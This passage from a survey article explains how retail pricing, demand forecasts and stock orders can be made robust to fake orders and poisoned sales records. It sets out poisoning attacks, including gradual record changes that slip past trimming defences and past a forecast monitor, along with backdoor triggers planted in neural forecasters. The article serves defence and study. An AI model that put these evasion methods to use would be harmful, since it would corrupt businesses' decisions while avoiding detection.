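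Gupta and colleagues removed most of the extra regret caused by having many features. Their method builds protection around an existing algorithm for honest markets, which gives a regret of O(Cd log log T). They reached O(C + log T) only for a single valuation, a known C and false answers that were all refusals. That would cover fake visitors who leave without buying, but not fake orders. They also showed that pricing is harder to protect than a search in which slightly high and slightly low guesses are penalised equally. In that kind of search, they note, false answers need only add C to the regret.

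*Decoupling Corruption and Horizon in Robust Contextual Pricing* removed the remaining multiplication by a function of T. When the seller knows C, the algorithm keeps two kinds of records. The first is a weight for each possible value of θ. After a sale, the algorithm multiplies the weights of values that imply a clearly higher valuation by 3/2 and those that imply a clearly lower one by 1/2. After a refusal, it does the reverse. A false answer can reduce the weight of the true θ, but never to zero.

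The second is a collection of separate *evidence sets*, each a list of products and the prices tested on them. If a set contains good prices for a 1-litre plastic kettle (£20) and a 1-litre steel one (£35), it can predict the 1.7-litre steel kettle as 0.7 × £20 + £35 = £49. When a product arrives, the seller does one of two things:

- If every set can predict the product's valuation, each one gives a cautious lower estimate. With 2k + 1 sets, of which at most k contain a bad record, the seller charges the (k + 1)th highest estimate.
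- If some set can't predict it, the seller offers a price near the middle of the weighting, updates the weighting and adds the result to a set that needs it.

Suppose there are five sets, two of them bad, and the estimates are £80, £48.99, £48.98, £48.97 and £20. The seller charges the third highest, £48.98. If both bad sets had produced high estimates, the third highest would still have come from a good set. There must be enough sets to allow for more than C bad records, because a sale doesn't show whether the price was close to the valuation, so honest but inaccurate records get into the sets too.

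The next table compares the bounds when the seller knows C. The last column shows the multiplier on C, assuming a million rounds and, for methods that use features, five features. These multipliers ignore constants, so they can be used to compare how the bounds grow but not to estimate how much money a shop would lose.

| Work | Regret | Multiplier on C |
|---|---|---|
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | d³C log² T | 50,000 |
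| Gupta and colleagues | Cd log log T | 22 |
| Kalupahana and colleagues (no features) | C + log T | 1 |
| *Decoupling Corruption and Horizon in Robust Contextual Pricing* | Cd + d² log T | 5 |

The newest bound isn't always the lowest, because it includes a fixed term, d² log T, which is about 500 here. If the hidden constants were equal, it would be lower than the bound of Gupta and colleagues only when there were more than about 30 false answers.

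When C is unknown, the new algorithm keeps a single evidence set and restarts it after a contradiction. It makes fewer random checks on products that resemble those it has already priced successfully. This adds a term of order d log² T to its loss. The paper also proves that a seller who doesn't know C can't reliably avoid the log² T term while keeping the loss from false answers proportional to C, even with a single valuation, a question Kalupahana and colleagues had left open. The proof compares an honest market with a valuation of 1/2 and a poisoned one with a valuation of 1. If the seller seldom tests prices above 1/2, some long stretch of rounds must contain very few such tests. An attacker can falsify everything before that stretch, then attack random rounds within it, and will hit all of those tests often enough to keep the price at 1/2. To prevent this, the seller has to test high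 prices more often, which loses sales in an honest market.

### When shoppers will pay different amounts

All these methods assume that every shopper values a given product equally. In the kettle example, everybody buys at £62 and nobody at £62.01, which is unrealistic. If shoppers differ, it is normal for some to refuse a good price, and the seller has to estimate a *demand curve*, which gives the share of shoppers who buy at each price. If that share is 1 − p at price p, a price of 0.50 sells to half of them and earns an average of 0.25 a round, which is the maximum.

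*Robust Dynamic Pricing with Demand Learning in the Presence of Outlier Customers* (Chen and Wang, 2022) studies this problem when a fraction ε of the T rounds have outlier customers like those in the assortment work. The seller doesn't know ε or the shape of the curve.

Chen and Wang first assume plenty of stock. Their method divides the price range into about T^(1/4) prices, or ten for 10,000 rounds, and draws one at random each time. It chooses the probabilities w_i to maximise

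w · L + (√t / η) × sum of (√w_i + √(1 − w_i))

where L lists the estimated total revenue of each price so far, t is the number of the round and η is a small constant. To estimate these totals fairly, the method gives a result more weight if it was unlikely to test that price. The first part of the formula favours prices with good records. The second keeps every probability above zero, so an early run of fakes can't permanently end the testing of a good price, as it can under UCB. As the evidence grows, the first part dominates and the best price gets most of the rounds.

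With limited stock, the best price may be higher. If demand is 1 − p and the shop has only enough kettles for 20 per cent of its visitors, it should charge 0.80, the *clearance price*, at which it expects to sell the last one at the end of the season. Chen and Wang find this price with a binary search that tests each middle price over a long period and compares average sales with the stock available. The margin of error is wide enough to cover the possibility that every outlier arrived in that period. With 10,000 rounds and ε at 1 per cent, the margin after 1,024 rounds at one price is 27 percentage points. Outliers account for 10 of those points and chance for the other 17, so the search would be very cautious even without outliers.

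The shop usually doesn't know whether it has enough stock, because that depends on the demand curve. A common solution is to test prices at the start of the season, but fake customers who arrive during the test could distort everything learned from it. Chen and Wang instead scatter the test rounds at random through a series of periods, each twice as long as the last. This is probably the easiest part of their work for a retailer to copy, because it doesn't require an estimate of ε.

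Ignoring logarithmic factors, the regret is of order εT + √T whether or not stock is limited, and no method can improve on that order. The theory requires the number of outliers to grow more slowly than the number of rounds, so it doesn't cover an attacker who falsifies a steady 1 per cent of records. The constants are also so large that, for the simple demand curve above, the regret bound exceeds all possible revenue until billions of rounds have passed, even with plenty of stock.

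The simulations are therefore more informative. At price p, ordinary demand was 1 − p, while outliers in the first rounds bought 5 per cent of the time whatever the price. If sales don't fall as the price rises, the highest price looks the most profitable, so an existing method without protection drifted towards high prices. Its regret rose sharply with only 5 per cent outliers, and more data often didn't help. Chen and Wang's method did consistently better than the existing one when there were outliers, but worse when there were none. Its performance changed little when half the outliers were spread through the season.

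They also tried adding outlier detection to the unprotected method. The detector fitted a straight demand line to past sales and discarded any result more than about two standard deviations from it. In general, fewer than 10 per cent of the results it flagged were real outliers, and it caught only 1 or 2 per cent of all outliers. With 10 per cent outliers, flagging results at random would have been about as precise. The detector probably failed because the earliest data came largely from outliers, so it treated their behaviour as normal. The test covered only one simple detector and one difficult pattern, so it doesn't rule out better methods of fitting the line, such as trimmed regression.

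### Starting from past sales

Most shops have years of sales records and won't want to start learning without them. Zhang, Zhu and Xie (2025), in *Contextual Online Pricing with (Biased) Offline Data*, combine old records with live sales when the old records may be biased and suggest the wrong price. If the seller knows an upper limit on the bias, the old records reduce regret when that limit is small, and the guarantee is no worse than for learning from live sales alone when it is large. If the seller doesn't know the limit, another version of the method still has an average regret per round that shrinks towards zero. Fake orders could cause such bias, although the analysis isn't specifically about attackers.

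*Doubly Robust Distributionally Robust Offline Contextual Pricing* (2026) presents a method that learns personalised prices from past sales without live experiments. The method uses information about how the shop assigned its past prices, and it protects against drift, meaning unfavourable changes in the market. A shop would still have to check whether the recorded purchases were real.

### What the theory leaves out

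The evidence for protected pricing consists of proofs and simulations, and none of the papers described here reports a test on real sales data. Chen and Wang simulated customers using invented demand curves, and the two 2026 algorithms for handling false answers were published without experiments.

Apart from Chen and Wang's work, the methods for handling false answers assume unlimited stock. A shop that has run out of stock records no sale at any price. If it treats those rounds as refusals, it will wrongly conclude that the price was too high.

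The theory is harder to apply to competitors' prices because it assumes that the features u are correct. A seller could include a rival's price as a feature, but the rival might show the seller's scraper a false price. If that lasts 30 days and the seller has 1,000 visitors a day, all 30,000 rounds have a wrong feature, and any of them may produce an answer that misleads the algorithm. One false price could therefore use up a corruption budget that would otherwise cover thousands of fake visitors.

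Contextual pricing can cover a whole range of kettles, but it treats each sale separately. In a shop, a cheaper steel kettle takes sales from the glass one beside it. Chen and Wang describe pricing several related products together as a technically challenging problem for future work. The assortment methods described earlier allow for this competition, but they choose which products to display at prices that are already set.

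Even without an attacker, shoppers who wait for a discount produce misleading refusals. A shopper who would pay £62 may leave at £60 because last week's price was £50. The methods above would count each such refusal towards C, so their guarantees lose most of their value if even 5 per cent of visitors wait. Chen and Farias (2018), in *Robust Dynamic Pricing with Strategic Customers*, study genuine customers who choose when to buy from a seller with limited stock. Huh and Kandasamy (2026), in *Strategy-robust Online Learning in Contextual Pricing*, address a related problem in which buyers misreport what they would pay in order to influence later prices, but their seller receives reported valuations, whereas an ordinary shop sees only whether people buy.

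Finally, shops can't test prices as freely as these algorithms do. The search for the kettle's price jumps from £50 to £75 after one sale, which a sensible cap on price changes would forbid. It may also show different prices, minutes apart, to two visitors who then tell each other what they saw. If the shop changes the price only once a day, the search and the 31 checks for a known budget of 30 take 101 days, even if every visitor responds honestly. However, when a price stays up all day, hundreds of visitors respond to it, and in a market with a single valuation, a few fakes among them couldn't change the majority response. The bounds of Kalupahana and colleagues don't cover daily prices, so a shop that works this way can still use the checks and the steps back, but without the guarantee.

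## How can a demand forecast resist false sales history?

When forecasting demand, a retailer has to judge from its records whether a jump in sales was real, and it may have few records to go by. It can't repeat last week's sales to check them, whereas a pricing algorithm can test a suspicious response to a price by offering that price again.

### One false week out of ten

Suppose a shop sells 100 kettles a week for ten weeks, but 100 fake orders raise the recorded total for week 10 to 200. The shop forecasts week 11 by fitting a straight line to the ten totals using *least squares*, which picks the line with the smallest sum of squared errors. The line rises by about 5.5 kettles a week and gives a forecast of 140, although real demand is still 100.

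The forecast is a weighted sum of the ten totals, and the weight on week k is

1/10 + (k − 5.5)/15

Week 10 has a weight of 0.4, so 100 fake orders in that week add 40 to the forecast. Week 4 has a weight of zero, so fake orders in that week have no effect. Week 1 has a weight of −0.2, so 100 fake orders in that week would make sales appear to be falling and cut the forecast by 20, to 80. An attacker who can only add orders can therefore raise or lower this forecast.

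The line misses the recorded total for week 10 by 65, more than twice its error in any other week. If the shop removes that record and fits the line again, the forecast returns to 100.

### TRIM: refit, discard, repeat

Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, turned this idea into a systematic method called TRIM. If the data contains n genuine records and p false ones, TRIM looks for a model and a set I of n records that together minimise

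(1/n) × (sum over the records in I of (f(x_i) − y_i)²) + λΩ(w)

Here y_i is the recorded value, f(x_i) is the model's prediction for it, and the last term is an optional penalty on large weights. Trying every possible set would take far too long, so TRIM alternates between choosing records and fitting the model:

1. Pick n records at random and fit the model to them.
2. Calculate the error on every record, including those left out, and keep the n records with the smallest errors.
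3. Fit the model to the records kept, then return to step 2. Stop when the total error no longer falls.

The method always stops, and in the researchers' tests it needed a few dozen rounds at most. They also prove a guarantee for the best possible solution. For at least n − p of the genuine records, its average squared error is no more than

n / (n − p)

times the error that a model trained only on genuine data would have (including the penalty, if there is one). With 1,000 genuine records and 200 false ones, the factor is 1.25. The proof makes no assumption about how the attacker chose the false records, but it doesn't cover the remaining genuine records. It also bounds errors on past data, not on next week's forecast.

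TRIM's alternating steps may also miss the best solution. Suppose fake orders double the kettle totals in weeks 8, 9 and 10, and the shop sets TRIM to drop three records. If the random start is weeks 1 to 5, 9 and 10, the largest errors are in weeks 5, 6 and 7, which are all genuine. TRIM drops them, fits again, finds the same three largest errors and stops. Its forecast is 223, which is worse than the 200 the shop would get with no defence. The shop can reduce this risk by running TRIM from many random starts and keeping the result with the lowest error.

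TRIM did much better in experiments than in that example. Jagielski and colleagues poisoned models that predicted doses of the blood-thinning drug warfarin, interest rates on loans and house prices, with false records making up 4 to 20 per cent of the data. The attack multiplied the average squared error by up to about 156. With 20 per cent of the data poisoned, it changed half of the patients' doses by an average of 139 per cent under one type of model. With TRIM, the error stayed within 1 per cent of an unpoisoned model's, except in one house-price test where it was 6 per cent lower, perhaps because TRIM also discarded some unusual but genuine sales.

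Older robust methods did badly in the same tests. RANSAC, which fits models to random samples and rejects records that fit them poorly, had 4.66 times the error of an unpoisoned model in one comparison. Huber regression, which gives large errors less influence, tripled the error compared with no defence. Jagielski and colleagues explain that these methods are designed to handle outliers, while their attack creates false records that resemble genuine ones.

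These results make TRIM look better than it is, because the researchers gave it the number of false records, which a shop wouldn't know, and didn't design the attack to evade it. The houses and patients were also separate cases with no order in time, whereas the last few weeks of a sales history can dominate the forecast.

### What later work added

TRIM now matters mainly as the starting point for later, stronger attacks and more flexible defences. *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience* (2020) describes an attack that chooses each false record to take account of those already added, so that together they do more damage. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) proves that poisoning can succeed against ordinary least squares however small the share of false records. In the kettle example, an attacker who can record any total needs to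 falsify only one week, since 1,000 sales in week 10 would raise the forecast to 460. Restricting totals to a plausible range would prevent this, but the attack on TRIM stayed within the range of the genuine data and still did great harm to undefended models.

Much of the later work on defences concerns electricity demand, which companies also forecast from past records. Hong and his co-authors proposed three robust models in *Robust regression models for load forecasting* (2018), after a case study in which four common forecasting models failed easily when the data was false. TRIM requires a known number of false records, but the method in *Cyberattack-resilient load forecasting with adaptive robust regression* (2022) estimates the contamination rate from the data and trims that share. It forecast better than standard robust regression in various settings. *Robust regression for electricity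 demand forecasting against cyberattacks* (2023) similarly found that methods which set their own trimming level from the data generally did much better than those with a fixed level.

A trimming level set too high removes good data. If a shop trims 20 per cent of a year's weekly totals, it loses ten weeks. Unless the model already allows for Christmas and the big sales, the weeks when they happen will have the largest errors and will probably be among the first removed, so the shop would forecast ordinary demand for December.

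*A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* (2025) offers a *spectral* test that can be run before any model is fitted. It looks for unusual directions of variation in the raw data, much as principal component analysis brings out groups of fake shoppers. The test would suit an attack in which many false records share a pattern, such as accounts that always order a kettle, a teapot and four mugs, but it would probably miss a single inflated week. The theory covers only linear regression with one shared false signal, although experiments on deeper models were encouraging. The paper also acknowledges that attackers could use it to design less visible attacks.

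### The rise that trimming can't see

Trimming removes records that don't fit the line, so an attacker can get round it by moving the line gradually. Suppose the attacker places 2 fake kettle orders in week 1, 4 in week 2 and so on up to 20 in week 10. The recorded totals then lie exactly on a rising line, so every error is zero and the forecast for week 11 is 122.

This takes 110 fake orders. Adding 40 kettles to the forecast in the same way would take 200, compared with 100 in the single-week attack that trimming defeats. In this simple market, trimming therefore at most doubles the number of fake orders an attacker needs. Real sales also vary from week to week, which makes fake orders harder to spot.

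The guarantee for TRIM doesn't apply here because it requires most records to be genuine. Only 10 per cent of the kettle orders are fake, but they falsify all ten weekly totals, so a forecast based on those totals has a contamination rate of 100 per cent. Some documented brushing may follow this pattern. If the accusations in Alibaba's lawsuit are true, the average shop bought less than 90 yuan of fake sales a week over two years.

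The table compares forecasts for week 11. Huber regression here counts an error r as r²/2 if |r| is at most 10 kettles, and as 10|r| − 50 otherwise. This limits the influence of any one week without discarding that week.

| What happened | Straight line | TRIM | Huber regression | Real demand, week 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 fake orders in week 10 | 140 | 100 | 106 | 100 |
| 100 fake orders in each of weeks 8 to 10 | 200 | 100 at best | 211 | 100 |
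| 110 fake orders, rising steadily | 122 | 122 | 122 | 100 |
| A heatwave doubles demand in weeks 10 and 11 (the product is a fan) | 140 | 100 | 106 | 200 |

The top and bottom rows have identical sales records, so no method that uses only weekly totals can forecast both correctly. TRIM performs best when the orders are fake and worst when the heatwave is real.

### A supermarket forecast that fell without an alarm

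Naveiro (2021), in *Adversarial attacks against Bayesian forecasting dynamic models*, simulated a gradual attack on a supermarket's forecast. The forecasting model estimates the probability of each possible level of daily sales, allows for a trend and a weekly pattern, and updates itself as new sales arrive. A monitor compares it with an alternative model. For day t, the ratio H_t is the probability that the current model gave to the recorded sales, divided by the probability that the alternative gave them. The monitor tracks

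V_t = H_t × min(1, V_(t−1))

and raises an alarm if V_t falls below a set threshold. Four days in a row with a ratio of 0.5 would reduce V to about 0.06, so the monitor can detect a run of slightly surprising days as well as one very surprising day.

The attacker could change the last three weeks of sales records and wanted the supermarket to order too little for the following weekend. He searched for changes that achieved this while keeping the lowest value of V as high as possible. The resulting changes lowered the recorded sales a little more each weekend, so the model adapted to what looked like falling demand. The best order for the weekend dropped from 136 units to 116 without setting off the monitor. The paper gives this as a cut of at least 20 per cent, but it is about 15 per cent. When the attacker instead looked for the smallest total change to the records, he got the same order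 but triggered an alarm.

The paper doesn't say whether the sales figures in this test came from a real shop. The attacker is an insider who knows the model, the data and the monitor. An outsider can't normally delete sales, but in Naveiro's other example the attacker only added records. A few false website visits in the last 20 of 500 periods raised a forecast from about 80 to more than 105, and the monitor did not detect that attack either. Retailers who watch for sudden breaks in their data therefore still need protection against slow changes, which can continue over many retrainings.

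### False inputs to a model that doesn't retrain

An attacker can distort a forecast without changing the model at all. Alfeld, Zhu and Barford (2016), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Autoregressive Models*, studied models that predict each value from the d values before it:

x_t = θ_1 x_(t−1) + θ_2 x_(t−2) + … + θ_d x_(t−d)

To forecast several days ahead, the model uses each prediction as an input for the next, as if it were a recorded value. The weights θ stay fixed, so the attack manipulates inputs and is not data poisoning in the strict sense, despite the paper's title. In a shop, it may become data poisoning at the next retraining, when the same false sales enter the training data.

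The paper's example uses weights of 0.5 and −0.6. If the values for Monday and Tuesday are 1 and 2, measured from the average, the forecasts for Wednesday to Friday are 0.4, −1 and −0.74. Adding 1 to Tuesday's value changes them to 0.9, −1.35 and about −1.2, so one false increase raises the next day's forecast and lowers the two after it. The attacker looks for the changes that bring the forecasts closest to a chosen target, within a limit on the size of the changes. For many realistic limits, such as a maximum number of fake visits a day, standard software can find the exact answer.

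Alfeld and colleagues tested this on US natural gas prices from 2014, with attackers who could only raise past values. One attacker created two false peaks in the ten-day forecast. Another tried to create two dips and was more successful with the second than the first. The only defence they examined was to reduce how much the attacker could change the data, and the damage fell to zero as that amount did. This result supports limiting how much any account can add to the sales records, but it doesn't help in choosing a forecasting method.

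More recent work suggests that attackers can also save effort by choosing when to attack. *INTARG* (Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues, 2026) targeted forecasts only when the model's confidence was high and the expected error was largest. This raised the prediction error by a factor of up to 2.42 while changing fewer than 10 per cent of time steps.

### Hidden triggers in neural forecasters

Like the language models described earlier, a neural forecaster can contain a backdoor. It forecasts normally until a particular pattern appears in recent sales, then produces the forecast the attacker wants. In a competition on spacecraft data, *Trojan Horse Hunt in Time Series Forecasting for Space Operations* (2025), the organisers poisoned models by adding pairs of identical patterns to the training data at regular intervals. The models learned to forecast a copy of the pattern soon after it appeared.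 Contestants had to work out the patterns from the poisoned models.

*Beyond Immediate Activation* (2026) describes an attack on three neural forecasters. The attack starts false patterns at 3 per cent of points in time and alters 30 per cent of the series at each. For a shop with 100 products and a year of daily sales, that would mean starting a false pattern on about 11 days and altering the sales figures of 30 products each time. An outsider would have to place a large number of fake orders to do this, but somebody with access to the database could edit the figures directly.

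Other attacks assume more control over training. *BadTime* (2025) alternates between adjusting the trigger and the forecasting model, which a supplier of ready-made models could do but an ordinary customer couldn't. *Mind the Intention* (2026), a study of electricity networks, chooses the false forecast by how much it harms the resulting decision rather than by the size of its error. The attacker can also supply the victim's training data, already poisoned. A retailer that bought a poisoned forecaster could not repair it by trimming its own sales records, because the false data would be in someone else's records. It could compare the model's forecasts with those of a simple average and have a person examine any large gap, though this would also flag many genuine peaks.

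As with recommenders, average accuracy is a poor way to detect poisoning, because an attacker can make even a linear model forecast one product wrongly and the others normally.

### Was the spike a promotion?

Records from outside the sales history can help to separate a false spike from a real one. If the shop ran a promotion in week 10, it can add a promotion term to the model:

sales = starting level + trend × week + lift × (1 if there was a promotion, otherwise 0)

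With the kettle totals, the fitted lift is 100, so the forecast for week 11 is 100 without a promotion and 200 with one. The shop can keep the promotion week in its data without treating the extra sales as a trend. Temperature, which fake shoppers can't change, can explain sales during a heatwave in the same way.

However, this makes promotions a good time to attack. If the promotion sold 150 kettles and fake orders made up the other 50, the model would attribute all the extra sales to the promotion, and the shop would over-forecast the next one by 50. Trimming would not help, because the promotion term fits that week perfectly. Estimating the effect from several promotions is safer. If four earlier ones each sold 150, the average of the five is 160 and the median is 150. The method also works only if someone has recorded the cause. A kettle that sells out after appearing on television looks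 just like one with fake orders until staff find out why.

Robust loss functions such as Huber's need no such record, and they keep some evidence from an unexplained week. In the table, Huber regression raises the forecast for the fan from 100 to 106 in the heatwave, slightly better than TRIM but still far below 200. Jiao, Tang and colleagues adapted Huber's method to electricity forecasting under attack and found that their version did better than the classic one in a large simulation. Neither version can detect a steady false rise that fits the trend.

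The shop could also build its forecast from several independent sources. Suppose ten regions each buy 10 fans a week, and one region receives 100 fake orders in week 10. Straight-line forecasts give 50 fans for that region and 10 for each of the others, or 140 in total. If the shop multiplies the median regional forecast by ten, it gets 100. A national heatwave that doubles sales everywhere raises every region's forecast to 14, so the median method gives 140. That is still too low, but the forecast now reflects part of a real rise rather than excluding it as false.

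Regional medians work only if the attacker's orders are concentrated in a few regions. Hired buyers spread evenly across the country would also produce a forecast of 140, while extra demand from a local festival would not change the total. The shop could instead compare orders with a different kind of record, such as parcels delivered and not returned. This check has the same strengths and limits as counting only the purchases that shoppers keep.

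## How much stock should be ordered when some recorded demand may be false?

If a shop sells 100 kettles a week on average and stocks exactly 100, it will run out in roughly half of all weeks, even if it forecast that average correctly. How much more it should stock depends on what a missed sale costs compared with a leftover kettle. The same comparison determines how many false records the order can withstand.

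### The best order is a quantile

The standard model of this choice is the *newsvendor problem*, in which a seller orders once, before knowing demand. Kumar and Mouchtaki (2026), in *What is the Value of Censored Data?*, write the cost of ordering a units when demand turns out to be D as

c_o · max(a − D, 0) + c_u · max(D − a, 0)

where c_o is the cost of each leftover unit and c_u is the profit lost on each missed sale. Suppose the shop buys a kettle for £30, sells it for £48 and can clear leftovers at £28. Then c_u is £18 and c_o is £2.

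One more kettle earns £18 if demand exceeds the order and loses £2 if it doesn't. The shop should keep adding kettles until the expected gain equals the expected loss, which happens when the probability that demand stays within the order is

β = c_u / (c_u + c_o)

Here β is 18 / 20, or 0.9, so the best order is the 0.9 *quantile* of demand, the level that demand doesn't exceed in 90 per cent of weeks. If weekly demand is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 200, the shop should order 180 kettles and can expect a profit of £1,620 a week.

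A shop that doesn't know the distribution of demand can take the 0.9 quantile of its past weekly totals instead. Researchers call this *sample average approximation*, and with genuine records it is hard to beat. In *Regret Optimality of Sample Average Approximation for Data-Driven Newsvendor Problems*, Lyu, Yuan and colleagues (2024) prove that, under certain conditions on demand, its total regret over T periods grows only as log T, and that no other method can improve on that rate. (Regret here is the cost above that of the best order.)

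### What false records do to a quantile

Suppose a share ε of the weekly totals is false and very large. If F(x) is the probability that real demand is at most x, the share of all records at or below x is (1 − ε)F(x). The shop orders the x at which this share reaches β, so

F(x) = β / (1 − ε)

The false records move the order from the β quantile of real demand to the β / (1 − ε) quantile. With 5 per cent false records, the 0.9 quantile becomes the 0.947 quantile and the order rises from 180 to 189.5. The mistake costs about £4.50 a week on average. False totals of 190 and 2,000 have the same effect, because a quantile depends on how many records lie above it, not how far above it they are. An attacker can therefore save money by keeping the false totals close to 190, where they are also harder to spot.

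The protection ends once ε exceeds 1 − β. Genuine records then make up less than 90 per cent of the data, so the 0.9 quantile falls among the false ones and the attacker determines the order size. Six false totals in a year of 52 weekly totals are enough. If 11 per cent of the totals are 2,000, the shop orders 2,000 kettles and can expect 1,900 to be left over, at a cost of £3,800.

Average demand has no such protection. If 5 per cent of the records are 2,000, the average rises from 100 to 195. A shop that fits a bell curve to the average and spread of its records, then orders the curve's 0.9 quantile, would order about 730 kettles instead of 174. Capping every record at a plausible maximum of 200 would bring the average back to 105 but leave the 0.9 quantile of the records at 189.5.

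The next table uses the same range of real demand for products with different values of β.

| β | Order with honest records | 5% of records very large | 5% of records zero | Share of large records that hands over control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 40 | 42.1 | 31.6 | above 80% |
| 0.5 | 100 | 105.3 | 94.7 | above 50% |
| 0.9 | 180 | 189.5 | 178.9 | above 10% |
| 0.96 | 192 | set by the attacker | 191.6 | above 4% |

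Inflated records most easily distort orders for goods with a high β. These include goods with high margins, as well as goods with modest margins whose leftovers keep their value, a group that covers much of what an ordinary shop sells. For a product with a low β, such as fresh fish that has to be thrown away, falsely low records are the greater danger. If 20 per cent of its records are falsely zero, the shop stops ordering it. An outsider can't easily create a day without sales, but a till fault or someone with database access can create a false record of one.

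All these shares are fractions of weeks, not of customer orders. An attacker who adds ten kettles to every weekly total falsifies every record, and the stock order rises by ten whatever the value of β. Customers who exaggerate their orders during a shortage may affect a supplier's records in the same way.

### Records from a slightly different market

The right way to measure how far demand data has moved from the truth depends on whether a few records are wildly wrong or many are slightly wrong. Besbes, Ma and Mouchtaki (2025) compare three such measures in *Beyond IID*. They allow each past record to come from a different distribution, provided that distribution is within a distance ε of the one that will generate future demand. They then study the worst regret that can remain when the seller has plenty of records.

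*Total variation* distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Replacing 5 per cent of records with arbitrary numbers changes the data by a total variation distance of at most 0.05. *Kolmogorov* distance is the same measure restricted to events of the form "demand is at most x". *Wasserstein* distance is the average amount by which demand would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, so adding ten kettles to every week's demand produces a distance of ten kettles.

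Ordering stock based on past data alone does nearly as well as any policy could under all three distances, because a slightly wrong order loses little money. For example, if somebody adds ten kettles to every weekly total, the shop orders 190 instead of 180 and loses about £5 a week.

Pricing is more sensitive to false records than ordering is. Most shops don't know what past shoppers were willing to pay. For a seller who has those records, setting the price that would have earned the most on them still works well when corruption is measured by total variation or Kolmogorov distance, but fails when it is measured by Wasserstein distance. For example, if every future shopper will pay at most £50 and every record is a penny too high, the seller charges £50.01 and sells nothing.

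The repair in *Beyond IID* is to lower the price by √(Mε), where M is the most anybody would pay. This reduction balances two losses. Lowering the price by δ loses at most δ on each sale. Since the records moved by ε on average, at most a share ε / δ of them can have moved by more than δ. Each of those can cost the seller up to M, which gives an average loss of at most Mε / δ per record. The two losses are equal when δ is √(Mε). With M at £100 and ε at one penny, the seller lowers the price by £1 to £49.01 and sells to everyone.

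The paper is about imperfect data in general, not attackers, but its total variation bound also covers a share ε of false records, so it is one of the few results on ordering that apply directly to poisoning. "Near the best" describes only how the loss grows with ε. When β is high, even a small ε can be too much, as the table shows. The price repair also requires the seller to know ε.

More records don't remove the error. *Asymptotic Optimality in Data-Driven Decision Making* (2025) simulates a new shop with no sales history that must learn from similar businesses, each with slightly different demand. When the shop simply trusted their data, its average regret levelled off well above zero. A steady share of fake sales records has the same effect, so the kettle shop's total loss grows by £4.50 every week rather than as log T.

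### Ordering for the worst plausible demand

*Distributionally robust* ordering is an alternative to trusting the records. The shop defines a set of demand distributions that it considers plausible and chooses the order a that solves

minimise over a: the largest expected cost of a under any distribution in the set

The idea goes back to Herbert Scarf in 1958. As *Likelihood Robust Optimization for Data-driven Problems* (2013) explains, Scarf's set contains every distribution with the same mean and variance as the observed data. His rule orders

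μ + (σ / 2) · (√(c_u / c_o) − √(c_o / c_u))

where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation. For the kettle this gives 177, close to the best order of 180. But it protects against a wrong guess about the shape of demand, not against false records. If 5 per cent of the totals are 2,000, they inflate both μ and σ, and the "robust" order is about 750.

The set should therefore match the likely fault in the data. Şen, Selvi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, suggest a total variation set whose radius equals the share of outliers for records that contain outliers, and a Wasserstein set for records from a shifted market. *Holistic Robust Data-Driven Decisions* (2022) gives a formulation that also handles noise and having few records. If less than a share α of the records is corrupted, then with high probability it does not underestimate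 the cost of any order. This protects a shop from unexpectedly high costs, but it doesn't guarantee that the chosen order is close to the best one.

Suppose the 5 per cent of false totals for the kettle are all 200, and the shop considers every distribution between 0 and 200 that lies within a total variation distance of 0.05 of its records. That set includes the true distribution, but the robust order is still about 188, barely below the 189.5 that the shop would have ordered with no defence. The method cannot identify the high records as the false ones, so it guards against errors in both directions.

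A second source of data can supply information that the first lacks. Şen and colleagues build a set of distributions around each source and consider only the distributions that lie in every set. A shop could combine a wide set around its long, suspect sales history with another around a small amount of trusted reference data. If the sets don't overlap, at least one set's radius must be too small, which would be a warning that the records contain more fakes than the shop assumed.

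Exact solutions can be slow because known methods consider every combination of records across the sources. Three sources with 300 records each give 27 million combinations. Şen and colleagues therefore use an approximation whose size grows only with the total number of records. In their experiments, which included a newsvendor ordering several products, this approximation did better on new data than methods that merge the sources.

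### The price of too wide a set

Guarding against a large set of possible demand distributions can make a retailer order too little, as an example in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization* (Fiechtner and Blanchet, 2025) shows. A newsvendor buys at 0.1 and sells at 2, so β is 0.95, and demand is normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. Based on 1,000 past records, the order is 116.60 units. Planning for the worst case within a Wasserstein distance of 10 lowers the order to 111.54 units, because the worst case for profit is low demand.

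The lower order earns about 0.4 more than the ordinary order if average demand turns out to be 90, but about 3 less if it turns out to be 110. Fiechtner and Blanchet similarly found that, across the bell curves in the set, the ordinary order earned more in most cases, and by much larger amounts. For a high-margin product, ordering for the worst case mostly means losing sales.

One proposal is to minimise the worst *regret*, meaning the profit a shop loses by not placing the best order for the demand that occurs. The shop calculates this loss for each plausible demand distribution and chooses the order whose largest loss is smallest. When stock costs little and margins are high, considering a wider set of distributions can justify a larger order, because the seller would lose most by running out. This is sensible when the records are genuine but few, but if fake customer orders have inflated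 recorded demand, it can add to the overstocking they cause.

Widening the set doesn't always move the order in the same direction, either. *Distribution-free expectation operators for robust pricing and stocking with heavy-tailed demand* (2024) studies sets that allow increasingly extreme demand. Worst-case cost always rose as the tails became heavier, but the order first rose and then fell, so a retailer can't control how cautious its order is simply by changing the width. It could use a check from *On the heavy-tail behavior of the distributionally robust newsvendor* (2018), which mixes the expected demand distribution with an adverse one and calculates how large the adverse share must be before the robust order does better. If that share is 40 per cent and the retailer fears only 5 per cent, the robust order isn't worth using.

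### When an empty shelf hides demand

Everything so far assumes that the shop records demand, but it usually records sales, which can't exceed the stock. If 150 people want a kettle and the shop has 100, the record shows 100 sold. Demand recorded this way is called *censored*. A shop that treats sales as demand will order too little, sell out again and collect more records that are too low.

Recent work shows how much a shop can learn from such records, but assumes that nobody has falsified them. Hssaine and Sinclair (2024), in *The Data-Driven Censored Newsvendor Problem*, prove that a shop can learn the best order only if it has previously stocked at least that much. If the kettle shop had never stocked more than 150, it could not learn from its data that 180 is best, however many years the data covered. *Towards Optimal Inventory Control under Censored Demand* (2026) makes the corresponding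 point for stock carried over from one period to the next, where records can guide a policy only within the range of demand that past stock levels covered.

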